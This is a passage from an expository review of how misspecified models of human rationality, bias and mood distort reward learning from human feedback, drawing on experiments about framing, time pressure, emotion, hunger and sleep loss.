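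If 60 percent of the labels are tired, the pooled rate is 0.4 × 88 + 0.6 × 21, or about 48 percent, and the learner infers that the shorter, worse answer is slightly better. The preference flips once more than 57 percent of the labels are tired. With a true gap of 3, it wouldn't flip at this mixture, because the pooled rate would be 57 percent. The learner therefore ranks answers correctly when the difference between them is big, but reverses some pairs when it is small.

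A more careful company would include pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one, and let the model score length separately. In those pairs she picks the better answer 86 percent of the time overall. From both kinds of pair together, the learner infers that quality is worth 0.43 and length is worth −0.47. It now correctly infers that she prefers higher quality, but it mistakes her reluctance to read for a preference for shorter answers. A chatbot trained on this reward would give up a point of quality to avoid a long answer.

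### Is it safer to assume less rationality?

The common advice to guess low when β is uncertain comes mainly from Ghosal and colleagues, who simulated people giving feedback in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The learner inferred the reward from only five pieces of feedback, using either a default β of 1, a β fitted to the person's answers under known rewards, or the true β. They scored each version by its regret, the amount of true reward a robot lost by acting on the inferred reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β did far better than the default and about as well as the true one. Using the default did much less harm when the person was more reliable than a β of 1 implies.

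The explanation for this asymmetry is mostly about overconfidence. If the person makes a mistake that costs her some amount of reward, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most

$$P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{true reward}) \le \exp(-\hat{\beta} \times \text{cost of the mistake})$$

where $\hat{\beta}$ is the assumed value. The higher it is, the faster a single mistake rules out the truth. Suppose the learner is choosing between the rater's true reward, under which A beats B by 1 point, and its opposite. One mistaken label multiplies the odds of the opposite by exp(2), or 7.4, if the learner assumes a β of 2, but only by 1.2 if it assumes 0.2. With five tired labels the wrong answer leads 41 percent of the time. If it leads by three to two, the learner that assumes 2 is 88 percent sure of the opposite, and the one that assumes 0.2 is 55 percent sure.

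Ghosal and colleagues also give a proof that underestimating β does no harm when the person chooses perfectly, because her true reward is then the best-fitting one at any assumed β. The proof doesn't hold in general because it leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. If she picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0.9, a candidate reward in which the other option is worth 0 fits her choice better than her true reward does. The simulations support a low guess without this proof, but they don't show that guessing low is harmless.

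This is compatible with the tolerance for a wrong β that Skalse and Abate proved, because their result assumes that the learner knows the person's behaviour exactly, while Ghosal's learner had only five labels. Labels constrain only the product of β and the reward, so halving the assumed β changes the learner's beliefs about this product in the same way as halving the width of its prior over the reward. Assuming a low β therefore makes the learner rely more on its prior, which is useful when it has five labels but makes almost no difference when it has millions.

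A more recent test fits this account reasonably well. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) used four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour. They trained their learner on each kind of demonstrator under each assumed value, with 30 repetitions and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. The pattern changed with more demonstrations, but overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. Their score compares how much probability the learner and the demonstrator put on the best action, so it could miss errors in how the learner weighs two goals against each other.

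A low guess for β gives the company in the examples above little protection against wrong safety weights. With plenty of labels, a learner that assumes a β of 0.2 infers weights of 10 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.1, and accepts the same bad trade. A strong prior hardly helps. If the same prior, centred on zero, almost outweighed an equal number of labels on each topic, the ratio of the weights would fall only from 10 to about 7.6, and giving up five units of safety for one of helpfulness would still look good. A cautious system with few labels might refuse the trade because it was unsure, but this protection disappears as labels accumulate.

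A low guess of β doesn't help either when people are reluctant to read long answers. It moves the inferred gap from −0.04 to −0.38, which makes the mistaken preference look stronger. A prior can shrink this gap towards zero but can't reverse its sign. Guessing low is sound advice when the learner has little data and the person makes random errors, but it doesn't correct for a bias or for a β that varies with the topic.

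In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of biased people, fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help when the person was too optimistic about her chances, partly because the best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value measured on known rewards didn't suit other rewards. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one given the correct model of the bias.

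The researchers also tried the method on seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner with the right β asked for comparisons. The sample was very small and the researchers deliberately made one kind of feedback harder than the other, but this is at least a case where a person's β varied for a known reason and accounting for that helped.

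### How quickly the reward goes wrong as the model does

The examples involve large errors about the rater. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors can also do large damage, but that under a certain condition they do only small damage. They measure the error in the learner's model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match and grows the more they differ.

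The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset of such actions, there could be a person who behaves exactly as the learner assumes, except that under her true reward function she is much more likely to choose the precise values in the dataset. These spikes can be so narrow that the learner's model of her is almost perfect overall, even though every data point falls on one. The learner can then infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. Nobody has habits like this, and Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is contrived.

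The good news needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Plot the logarithm of the probability of a choice against the reward parameters θ that the learner is trying to infer. The curve has to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount $c$, and this must be true of both the person and the model. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}$$

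so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Roughly, the condition says that if raising a reward has made an option less attractive, raising it further can't make the option attractive again. Most simple choices behave like this, but Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task that doesn't. Going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, and not in between.

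A person who switches modes can fail the condition. With a single known β, the log-probability of a choice between two answers bends downwards as long as the gap between them stays within a limited range. With an unrecorded half-and-half mixture of β = 2 and β = 0.2, it doesn't. Suppose the rater picks B, and the learner considers how much worse than A it could be. When the gap is small, each extra point makes the pick noticeably harder to explain. By the time B is 3 points worse, the rater was almost certainly tired (β = 0.2), and for a tired rater another point hardly matters. The curve therefore flattens out, and to do so it bends upwards around a gap of 1.

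The bound therefore doesn't cover hidden changes of mode, though the errors may still be small, because the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. Recording the mode of each label restores the downward bend for a choice like this one. But the bound is proportional to the model's error, so it guarantees little when that error is as large as assuming a β of 2 when the true value is 0.2.

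The bound can also be too loose to use. For a person with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues limit the KL divergence to

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde{\gamma})(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde{\gamma}-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\tilde{\gamma}$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

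The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby square worth 1 point and a more valuable goal beyond some lava. The learner tried to infer the goal's value from her behavior. The person was either short-sighted or too sure that her moves would work. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the learner's model of the person. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad and the simulated pilot either misjudged her engines or was still learning to fly.

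In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate the players, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred position of the pad improved steadily. This is good evidence that better models of people give better rewards, and that a slightly imperfect model does not ruin the inference. It is weaker evidence about modes, because the network averaged ten people into one fixed way of playing. The reward also had only one unknown number, so the test could not show whether a misjudged mode distorts the relative weights of two goals.

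### When imperfect choices carry more information

Tired labels do harm in these examples because the learner treats them as alert ones. If it uses the correct β for each label, tired labels become useful, and sometimes more useful than alert ones. *Fisher information* is a standard measure of how much information one label provides about the gap. Here it equals $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the rater picks the better answer. For a gap of 1, one alert label provides as much information as about 42 tired ones. For a gap of 3, the two kinds provide about the same amount. For a gap of 5, one tired label provides as much as about 43 alert ones, because an alert rater picks the better answer practically every time whether the gap is 3 or 5, so the learner can no longer tell those gaps apart from her choices.

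Chan and colleagues found that the same is true of many biases. In one of their simulations, a driver merging into traffic has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed and other things. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so a learner watching her finds out almost nothing about her reward. A driver who plans only three steps ahead sometimes leaves the road to overtake, but only if she cares a lot about speed. A learner that knows she is short-sighted gets about half of the possible information about her reward.

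They also generated 20 random decision problems with 64 candidate rewards each. For every bias they tried except loss aversion, a correctly modelled biased person was more informative than a perfectly rational one at one or more strengths of the bias. But when the learner wrongly treated the biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore her behaviour. In many cases, getting the type of bias right was enough, even if its strength was wrong.

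This suggests that a company would gain more from knowing that its evening raters avoid long answers than from knowing whether the effect is 1.5 or 1.2. This is an extrapolation, because the people were all simulated and each had a single fixed bias.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied people who change by getting better at a task. Their simplest example has two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If the outcome is completely random, an expert's choice reveals nothing about which fruit she likes. A beginner doesn't know the outcome is random, so two presses in a row can be evidence of her preference even though neither would be on its own. If she gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples, and if she switches, she probably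 doesn't.

Giles and Chan simulated a beginner in a grid world with 25 possible rewards, where random guessing would give the true reward a probability of 4 percent. A learner that assumed the beginner's behaviour never changed gave the true reward barely more than 4 percent after 181 demonstrations. The learner did about as badly when it treated an expert as a beginner. As with the biases, a rough model was often enough. For one kind of beginner, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent under most settings of its assumed learning rule, even though nearly all of those settings were wrong.

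The harm was greatest in the earliest demonstrations, before the beginner had settled down. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before data collection starts. Rehearsal removes the mode at the start of a session but not the mode at the end, which it may increase if it makes the session longer.

### Designers in a hurry

Inverse reward design also assumes a fixed β, in this case the designer's. Suppose Alice is deciding how heavily her robot should penalise grass. In the training environment, the robot loses 2 points for the time it takes to go round the grass. It crosses the grass if she writes a small penalty and goes round if she writes a large one. The true penalty for crossing is either 1 point, which makes crossing better than going round by 1 point, or 5 points, which makes it worse by 3.

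She writes the small penalty. Under the rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, with a β of 2, the probability that she would do this is 88 percent if the true cost is 1 and 0.25 percent if it is 5, so the robot concludes that the lower cost is about 356 times better supported. If she was in a hurry and her β was really 0.2, the probabilities are 55 and 35 percent, and the lower cost is only 1.6 times better supported, so the robot is nearly certain of the lower cost when it should treat the question as open.

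Assuming a low β helps more here than it did for the company, because a single written reward is very little data. But the robot then also discounts the numbers Alice chose with care, and if it plans for the worst, it will go around every patch of grass.

It wouldn't correct a systematic habit, and people who write rewards seem to have one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically considered each situation and action separately and scored how good it was compared with the others. But reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time. If a designer gives a robot a point for every moment it spends near the target, the robot may do best by staying nearby and never reaching it. In the terms used for the rater, this is a bias change or a permanent bias, and Chan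 and colleagues' results suggest modelling it. The system could treat the numbers as ratings of single moments and work out separately what total they imply.

Testing catches some of these mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how research teams responded when asked how they had designed the rewards in their published work on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car learned to drive acceptably. This fits the assumption in inverse reward design that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training.

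But Booth and colleagues found that rewards tuned in this way can overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings, and about two thirds of the experts in their study produced such a reward. Alice accepts a reward because of how her own algorithm behaved when trained on it, possibly in a short run late in the day. If a system uses a better algorithm to work out what behaviour the reward leads to, it will wrongly assume that she chose that behaviour.

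The effect of hurry is harder to establish. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared how long people took to write a reward for one grid world at a time with how long they took when the reward had to work in all of them at once. The experiment didn't put the designers under time pressure, so it can't show whether hurried designers make noisier choices or rely more on scoring single moments. A lower β would help only if their choices were noisier.

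## Laboratory experiments on framing, time pressure and emotion

Time pressure might make a person's choices noisier, or it might push them in one direction. Experiments can help separate the two. Experimenters randomly assign people to conditions or put each person through all of them, so a systematic difference in choices comes from the condition rather than from who is in it. A scale change, which makes choices more or less noisy, moves a person's choice rates towards or away from 50 percent but never across it, as long as β stays positive, whereas a bias change can move them across. A taste change can too, and ruling that out requires a reason to think the experiment didn't change what the person wants.

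### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain programme. Different descriptions of the same options are called *frames*.

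Changes in β could just about produce the 50-point swing that Tversky and Kahneman found, because each student saw only one frame. In one person, a swing that large would be far too big to be noise. Suppose 44 percent of students prefer the certain programme and 56 percent prefer the gamble. If talk of lives saved made those who prefer the certain programme choose perfectly and the others choose at random, 44 + 28 = 72 percent would take the certain programme. If talk of deaths did the reverse, 22 percent would. These match the observed rates. Nobody proposes this as an explanation, and it requires each frame to affect the two kinds of student in opposite ways. But 50 points is the largest swing that changes in β could produce between separate groups, so a smaller framing effect between such groups doesn't rule them out. Ruling them out requires the same person to choose in both frames.

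The effect is solid, and Joe and Leif (2013) found that it survives precise wording. Their post *Exactly*, on the blog Data Colada, tested the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that the effect came from loose wording. On his account, a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the certain programme really is better in the "saved" version.

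BITSS's *A replication example* describes the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories in 11 countries tried to replicate 13 published effects, including gain-loss framing. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) reports that ten of the 13 replicated consistently. Framing was one of the ten, although the effect was only about half as large as in 1981. The 13 effects differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between participants inside and outside the United States.

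### The same person in both frames

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, had each person make choices about imaginary money in both a gain frame and a loss frame, with and without a deadline. In a typical trial, participants received $78 but were told they couldn't simply keep it. They could take a sure $20 or accept a gamble with a 26 percent chance of keeping all $78 and a 74 percent chance of losing it. The sure option read "Keep $20" in the gain frame and "Lose $58" in the loss frame, while the gamble looked the same in both. The 195 students in the main experiment saw 72 such problems in each frame without a time limit, and the same problems again with one second per choice.

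Without a deadline, participants gambled on 40 percent of problems in the gain frame and 59 percent in the loss frame. The frames came in random order, so if their tastes were changing, their attitude to risk would have to switch every few seconds, depending on whether the screen showed "keep" or "lose". A change in bias is the more natural description. The wording could change what someone got out of the choice if she disliked the experience of losing, but that is hard to believe about hundreds of imaginary losses.

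The options were also worth the same on average (26 percent of $78 is about $20). For someone who cares only about average winnings, β therefore multiplies a reward gap of zero, and her choice rate reflects only the effect of the frame. With a one-second deadline, the students gambled on 31 percent of problems in the gain frame and 65 percent in the loss frame. The difference between the frames in log-odds grew from about 0.77 to 1.42. Both rates moved away from 50 percent, whereas a fall in β would have moved them towards it.

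The two conditions in this first experiment differed in more than time. When the students had unlimited time, they were told to maximise their money and saw their winnings after every choice. When they had one second, they were told only to respond quickly and got feedback only if they were too late. Guo and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment, which paid 13 students for their choices over four sessions and gave the same feedback throughout. A third experiment compared a one-second limit with a three-second limit. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, then replicated the original task with real payments and a preregistered plan. The table gives the share of problems on which people gambled, first with more time and then with less.

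| Experiment | People | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 1 | 195 | 40% → 31% | 59% → 65% | 19 → 34 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 2 | 13 | 54% → 49% | 66% → 68% | 13 → 18 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 3 | 52 | 58% → 51% | 62% → 65% | 4 → 14 points |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | 52% → 34% | 64% → 64% | 12 → 30 points |

The gap widened in every experiment. In the replication, the standardised size of the framing effect (Cohen's d) doubled from 0.75 to 1.52. But time pressure had little or no effect in the loss frame in two of the four experiments, and Roberts and colleagues point out that earlier studies had also found a weaker effect in that frame.

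This asymmetry matters for a learner that pools choices from the two frames. In the first experiment, a learner that assumes a β of 1 would infer from the hurried choices that the sure option is better by 0.80 if it used only the gain frame, and that the gamble is better by 0.62 if it used only the loss frame. If it pooled equal numbers of choices from both frames, the gambling rate would be 48 percent, and it would infer that people are nearly indifferent. The unhurried choices give almost the same result, so balancing the frames removes nearly all of the bias. Balancing doesn't do this in the replication, where the pooled rate is 58 percent with unlimited time and 49 percent with one second. The learner would therefore infer a taste for gambling from the unhurried choices and none from the hurried ones. Balancing works only if haste shifts choices by about the same amount in each frame,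 in opposite directions. It also assumes that a person's true preference lies midway between her answers in the two frames, which choice data can't confirm.

### Does haste add noise or change direction?

This task is a poor test of β because its options have equal average value. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) used options that differed in value, in four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. People chose, for real money, between a sure gain and a 50 percent chance of a larger one, and in a separate block between a sure loss and a 50 percent chance of a larger one. These were actual gains and losses, whereas Guo and colleagues had described the same outcome in two ways. One group had at most seven seconds to answer. Another had to wait seven seconds, or 20 in the Austrian experiments,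 before answering.

Overall, the hurried group gambled less often for gains (61 percent of choices against 67) and more often to avoid losses (53 percent against 46). We can't tell from these rates alone whether haste changed people's attitude to risk. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) give an example in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*. If people take the riskier of two gambles 40 percent of the time when calm and 45 percent when hurried, they may have become bolder, or they may have the same attitude as before and be making more random mistakes, which push any rate towards 50 percent.

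The hurried group showed clear signs of extra noise. Between 17 and 29 percent of its members gave inconsistent answers, such as taking a sure 40 kronor over the gamble but refusing a sure 45, compared with 3 to 15 percent of the group that had to wait. Kirchler and colleagues therefore fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that separates noise from attitude to risk. A curve for the person's attitude to risk determines what each option is worth to her, measured as the sure amount in dollars that she finds equally good. The parameter ξ measures noise and replaces 1/β. For gains, the estimate of ξ was 0.62 in the waiting group and 0.89 in the hurried group, so haste lowered β by about 30 percent. For losses, haste lowered β by about 22 percent.

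Attitudes to risk also changed slightly. According to the fitted curves, a 50 percent chance of winning $10 was worth a sure $4.72 to people who had waited and $4.58 to people who had hurried. Those who had waited would have paid $4.42 to escape a 50 percent chance of losing $10, and those who had hurried would have paid $4.06. Hurrying therefore produced both a scale change and a small bias change.

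These estimates suggest that haste alone does less damage than in the worked examples, where the rater's β fell to an invented quarter or tenth of its alert value. A fall of 30 percent, from 1 to 0.7, would take her from 88 percent correct to 80 when one answer is 2 points better. If she judged helpfulness at leisure and safety under this much haste, the learner would underweight safety by a factor of about 1.4 rather than ten. It would still make some wrong trade-offs, but only when the two sides were fairly close. The estimates come from small gambles, however, and how well they apply to chatbot answers is a guess.

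One of the Austrian experiments also had a group with no time rule. This group gambled on 45 percent of the loss choices, the same as the hurried group, while the people who had to wait gambled on 40 percent. For losses, then, the compulsory wait changed people's choices but the seven-second limit did not. This does not fit well with the usual view that people reason normally until haste disturbs them, because the experimenters had to impose careful reasoning. The results for gains were less clear, because the hurried and waiting groups behaved alike in that experiment. The noise in people's choices fit the usual view better, since people without a time rule were less noisy than the hurried group and noisier than those who waited.

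The direction in which time pressure biases choices is less certain than its effect on noise. In *Tempus fugit*, Kocher and colleagues (2013) found that time pressure made people avoid risk more when facing losses, the opposite of Kirchler's result, and had no effect for gains. Their two experiments were smaller than Kirchler's, with 176 and 95 people, and had a stricter time limit of four seconds. They compared hurried people with people who could decide at their own pace and didn't estimate noise separately, so random error may have affected what looks like a change in risk attitude.

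Olschewski and Rieskamp found that time pressure made choices noisier but did not systematically change people's attitude to risk. In their first experiment, 43 students chose between pairs of gambles, with either two or 30 seconds for each choice. In the second, with 60 students, the short limit depended on each person's own speed and averaged about four seconds. When hurried, people took the riskier gamble slightly more often, 40 percent of the time compared with 36 in the first experiment and 38 compared with 34 in the second. In the fitted model, noise accounted for this increase. β, which is lower when choices are noisier, fell to just under half of its unhurried value in the first experiment and to about 72 percent in the second, while the estimated change in attitude to risk was close to zero in both. Two other formulas for the noise led to the same conclusion.

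The second experiment included pairs in which one gamble was better regardless of a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people picked it 3 percent of the time without much pressure and 10 percent of the time under pressure. When the worse gamble was the safer one, the rate rose from 17 to 22 percent. We can count these choices as mistakes without modelling people's preferences, so they are the most direct evidence here for a scale change.

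But some people's choices were better explained by a shortcut than by a weighing of all the outcomes. The most common shortcut was to compare the two gambles' worst outcomes. The estimated share of people using a shortcut rose under pressure from 4 to 23 percent in the first experiment and from 21 to 38 percent in the second, though the second rise was not statistically clear. A person who looks only at the worst outcomes will seem more cautious than she is, so switching to this shortcut is a bias change.

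The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested for different effects. Guo and colleagues varied the frame and kept the options equal in value, so their task could reveal a bias but hardly any noise. Olschewski and Rieskamp could detect noise because they varied the options' values, but they described every gamble in the same way and so could not test for framing effects. Time pressure may well make a person's choices both noisier and more susceptible to framing, in which case a learner that allows for only one of these changes will misinterpret them.

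### Two systems of reasoning, or less time to look?

Many psychologists explain the results with two systems of reasoning. In Kahneman's version, System 1 is fast, automatic and emotional, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. On this account, the word "lose" triggers a System 1 reaction, and people need time to work out with System 2 that the two descriptions are equivalent, so a deadline leaves the first reaction uncorrected. Guo and colleagues interpret their results this way. They also cite a 2006 brain-imaging study in which choices that followed the frame were associated with activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and people who resisted the frame showed more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

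On this account, people who deliberate more should also be less susceptible to frames, but the evidence for that is thin. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) describes earlier findings as mostly small and several of the studies as poorly designed. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) studied 86 people in *Memory reflected in our decisions* and found clear framing effects in those with high working memory capacity but none in those with low capacity. They suggest that the high-capacity group was more biased because it thought about the problem in more detail. Kirchler and colleagues got a mixed result with a three-question test of whether people check an answer that springs to mind. High scorers gambled less than low scorers to avoid losses (38 percent against 51), but the two groups hardly differed for gains.

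Results with longer deadlines also count against the theory. In 1993 Svenson and Benson gave people 40 seconds for the disease problem and for choices among lotteries, and this limit weakened the framing effects. They concluded that the effects grow as a person thinks. Guo and colleagues, who set a much shorter limit of one second, suggest that people may have used different strategies in the two studies.

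Roberts and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require a second system. They tracked the eyes of 40 people during the gambling task. In the gain frame, people looked at the sure option first on 58 percent of trials with unlimited time and 68 percent with one second. The increase was probably because the sure gain was a disc in a single shade that they had learned to associate with winning, which is easy to spot from the corner of the eye. Under time pressure, people decided after looking at only one option on 54 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent when they had time, and they nearly always chose that option. In the gain frame, this led to more sure choices. In the loss frame, time pressure changed neither where people looked first nor what they chose.

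When hurried people looked at both options, they tended to choose the one they saw last. They seem to have taken the first option if it was good enough and looked at the second if it wasn't. In most cases they were indeed less likely to check the second when the first had a high value.

The eye-tracking data fit the choices well, but they don't settle the dispute. Roberts and colleagues had predicted that looking at the sure option first would strengthen the framing effect under time pressure. It didn't, and only after seeing the data did they arrive at the simpler explanation that people choose what they look at. They also only recorded where people looked. Controlling where people look would give stronger evidence that it affects what they choose.

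Frames may also affect deliberation itself by changing what a person thinks of first. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, asked people to list their reasons as they considered a version of the disease problem. Those who read the gain frame listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often, and these differences helped explain their choices.

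Both sides agree that haste changes people's bias in this task, but their explanations imply different models of the person. If a deadline exposes a separate emotional system, a learner could study that system's biases once and correct for them wherever people hurry. If a deadline instead cuts the search short, the bias depends on how the options are displayed, and different colours or spacing could shrink or reverse it. In that case, a hurried person who chooses the sure option without looking at the gamble has found it good enough to stop searching, but her choice is no evidence that she preferred it to the gamble.

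The search account better fits the conflicting results so far. Roberts and colleagues note that time pressure has strengthened framing in studies that used pictures and weakened it in studies that used text, and they suggest that people under pressure attend to the two differently. A rater comparing chatbot answers works almost entirely with text, so time pressure may not affect her in the same way as it affected students looking at pie charts.

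### Fear and anger

Emotion could change a person's choices by changing how likely she thinks various outcomes are or how much she minds a risk, and a learner would need to tell these apart. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported both effects. Fearful people were pessimistic about their futures and avoided risk, while angry people were optimistic and sought it. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, even though anger and fear are both unpleasant.

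The paper contains four studies. In the first, 75 students answered the disease problem in both frames. Fearful students leaned towards the certain programme and angry students towards the gamble, whichever frame they read. In the second and third, 601 and 118 people judged the chances of events in their own lives. These three studies measured emotional traits, such as how often a person generally feels angry. Because they compare different people, they give little evidence about what happens when one person becomes angry. Only the fourth study induced fear or anger in people and then compared their judgements.

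Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans, following a plan that reviewers had approved before the data came in. They chose the original paper partly because nobody seemed to have published a direct replication in two decades, and partly because some of its results were statistically weak. They found support for the link between emotion and optimism, at least for positive events and for events whose causes and chances are unclear, but not for the link between emotion and risky choices in the disease problem.

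The results for optimism also differ somewhat from the original finding. Considered separately, fear correlated negatively with optimism (−0.39) and happiness positively (0.46), as expected. Anger was associated with slightly less optimism (−0.15), although the original claim is that angry people are more optimistic. Lu and colleagues also tested the three emotions jointly, which can give a different result for each one because they overlap a good deal.

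If this result holds, emotion's effect on beliefs is better supported than its effect on preferences. A frightened investor who sells her shares may have the same preferences as last week but think a crash is more likely, which is a bias change. A learner that assumed she judged the odds correctly would infer that she had become averse to risk. Skalse and Abate's results on wrong dynamics apply here.

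*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 136 results from 68 samples, covering 9,544 people. On average, fear was associated with fewer risky decisions and higher estimates of risk. The correlation was 0.22, a small to moderate effect that accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people. Results varied widely across studies. The meta-analysis also combined experiments that induced fear with surveys that measured it, and risky choices with estimates of risk, so we can't tell from the average whether fear changes people's choices, their estimates of risk, or both.

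Even the direction of anger's effect on risk taking may depend on who is angry. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, 2017) reported new experiments and a meta-analysis in which the effect differed between men and women. A learner that applied the same correction to every angry person would therefore probably make some inferences worse.

### Arousal, hunger, stress and sleep loss

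Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein published a famous experiment on sexual arousal in 2006. They asked 35 male students how appealing they found various sexual activities, whether they would do morally questionable things to obtain sex, and whether they would use a condom. Some answered while aroused and others while not. The aroused men found more of the activities appealing, were more willing to do questionable things for sex, and were less inclined to use a condom.

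These answers don't all have the same explanation. Finding an activity more appealing looks like a change in taste, because what a man enjoys may differ when he is aroused. Skipping the condom looks more like planning less far ahead, since he presumably still minds catching a disease. The experiment can't confirm either interpretation because it had a very small sample and recorded only what the men said they would do.

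Loewenstein had earlier named a related error, the *hot-cold empathy gap*. People in a calm state underestimate how much hunger, pain, anger or desire will affect them, and people in such a state underestimate how much their wants will change when it passes. If Loewenstein is right, asking a person when she is calm what she would want if she were not is an unreliable way to deal with changing modes, because her answer will often be wrong.

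In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked 200 people to choose a snack to receive a week later, either in the late afternoon, when they would be hungry, or just after lunch, when they would be full. Some people were hungry when they chose and some had just eaten. People picked more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon, which makes sense if hunger changes what they enjoy and they foresaw this taste change. But they also picked more unhealthy snacks if they were hungry when they chose, which is a bias change, because that hunger would be gone by the time the snack arrived. When the day came and they could choose again, many more people wanted an unhealthy snack than had asked for one in advance.

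The design delays the reward, so a person's state when she chooses differs from her state when she eats. This lets us distinguish two of the explanations for why the hungry shopper bought pastries, which we could not do from her receipt. The design still assumes that hunger today doesn't affect how good a snack will taste next week, but few people would dispute that.

Stress seems to push choices in roughly the same direction as deadlines did in Kirchler's experiments. Kirchler and colleagues cite one experiment in which acute stress made people more cautious about gains and bolder about losses, and another in which stress made people more averse to risk. Giving people the stress hormone cortisol had a similar effect. The cortisol result is helpful because a hormone is unlikely to affect choices by taking up people's time. These effects look like changes in bias, but without separate estimates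 of noise, some of the shift in choices could be a change in scale, as it could in the early work on deadlines.

One might expect lost sleep to cause a pure scale change, since a tired person is slow and careless. In 2011 Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues tested volunteers on gambles after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Without sleep, people moved from protecting themselves against losses towards seeking larger gains. The size of this shift was not related to how much their alertness had dropped. A learner that responded to a sleepless night by lowering β would therefore miss part of what had changed. (Mental fatigue from long work is a separate matter with a more troubled record of replication.)

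### From the laboratory to ordinary work

These experiments show that brief changes in circumstances cause changes in choice, and that the changes are often more than noise. For reward learning, it would also help to know how common each mode is outside the laboratory. The experiments reveal little about this, because the experimenter arranges for about half of a person's choices to come from each mode. The frequency matters because a tired rater's reluctance to read long answers, for example, reverses the preference a learner infers only if it affects enough of the labels.

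We also learn little from these experiments about how long a mode lasts by itself, though the learner's task is far easier if modes persist. Roberts and colleagues switched people between hurry and leisure every 40 trials and told them when, so the experimenters determined how long each mode lasted. The studies of emotion usually take one measurement soon after inducing the feeling, or measure a lasting trait instead.

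Laboratory experiments also tend to lose the people whose choices are noisiest. Guo and colleagues tested 74 students in their third experiment and dropped 22 who made too many mistakes on easy questions. Roberts and colleagues excluded 14 of 61 people for the same reason. Deadlines filter people further. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2019) found that people differ considerably in how well they cope with time pressure, so those who answer in time differ from the rest in their habits and traits. Such exclusions are reasonable for studying framing in people who understood the task, but a company that keeps every label will probably see larger changes in β than the published estimates.

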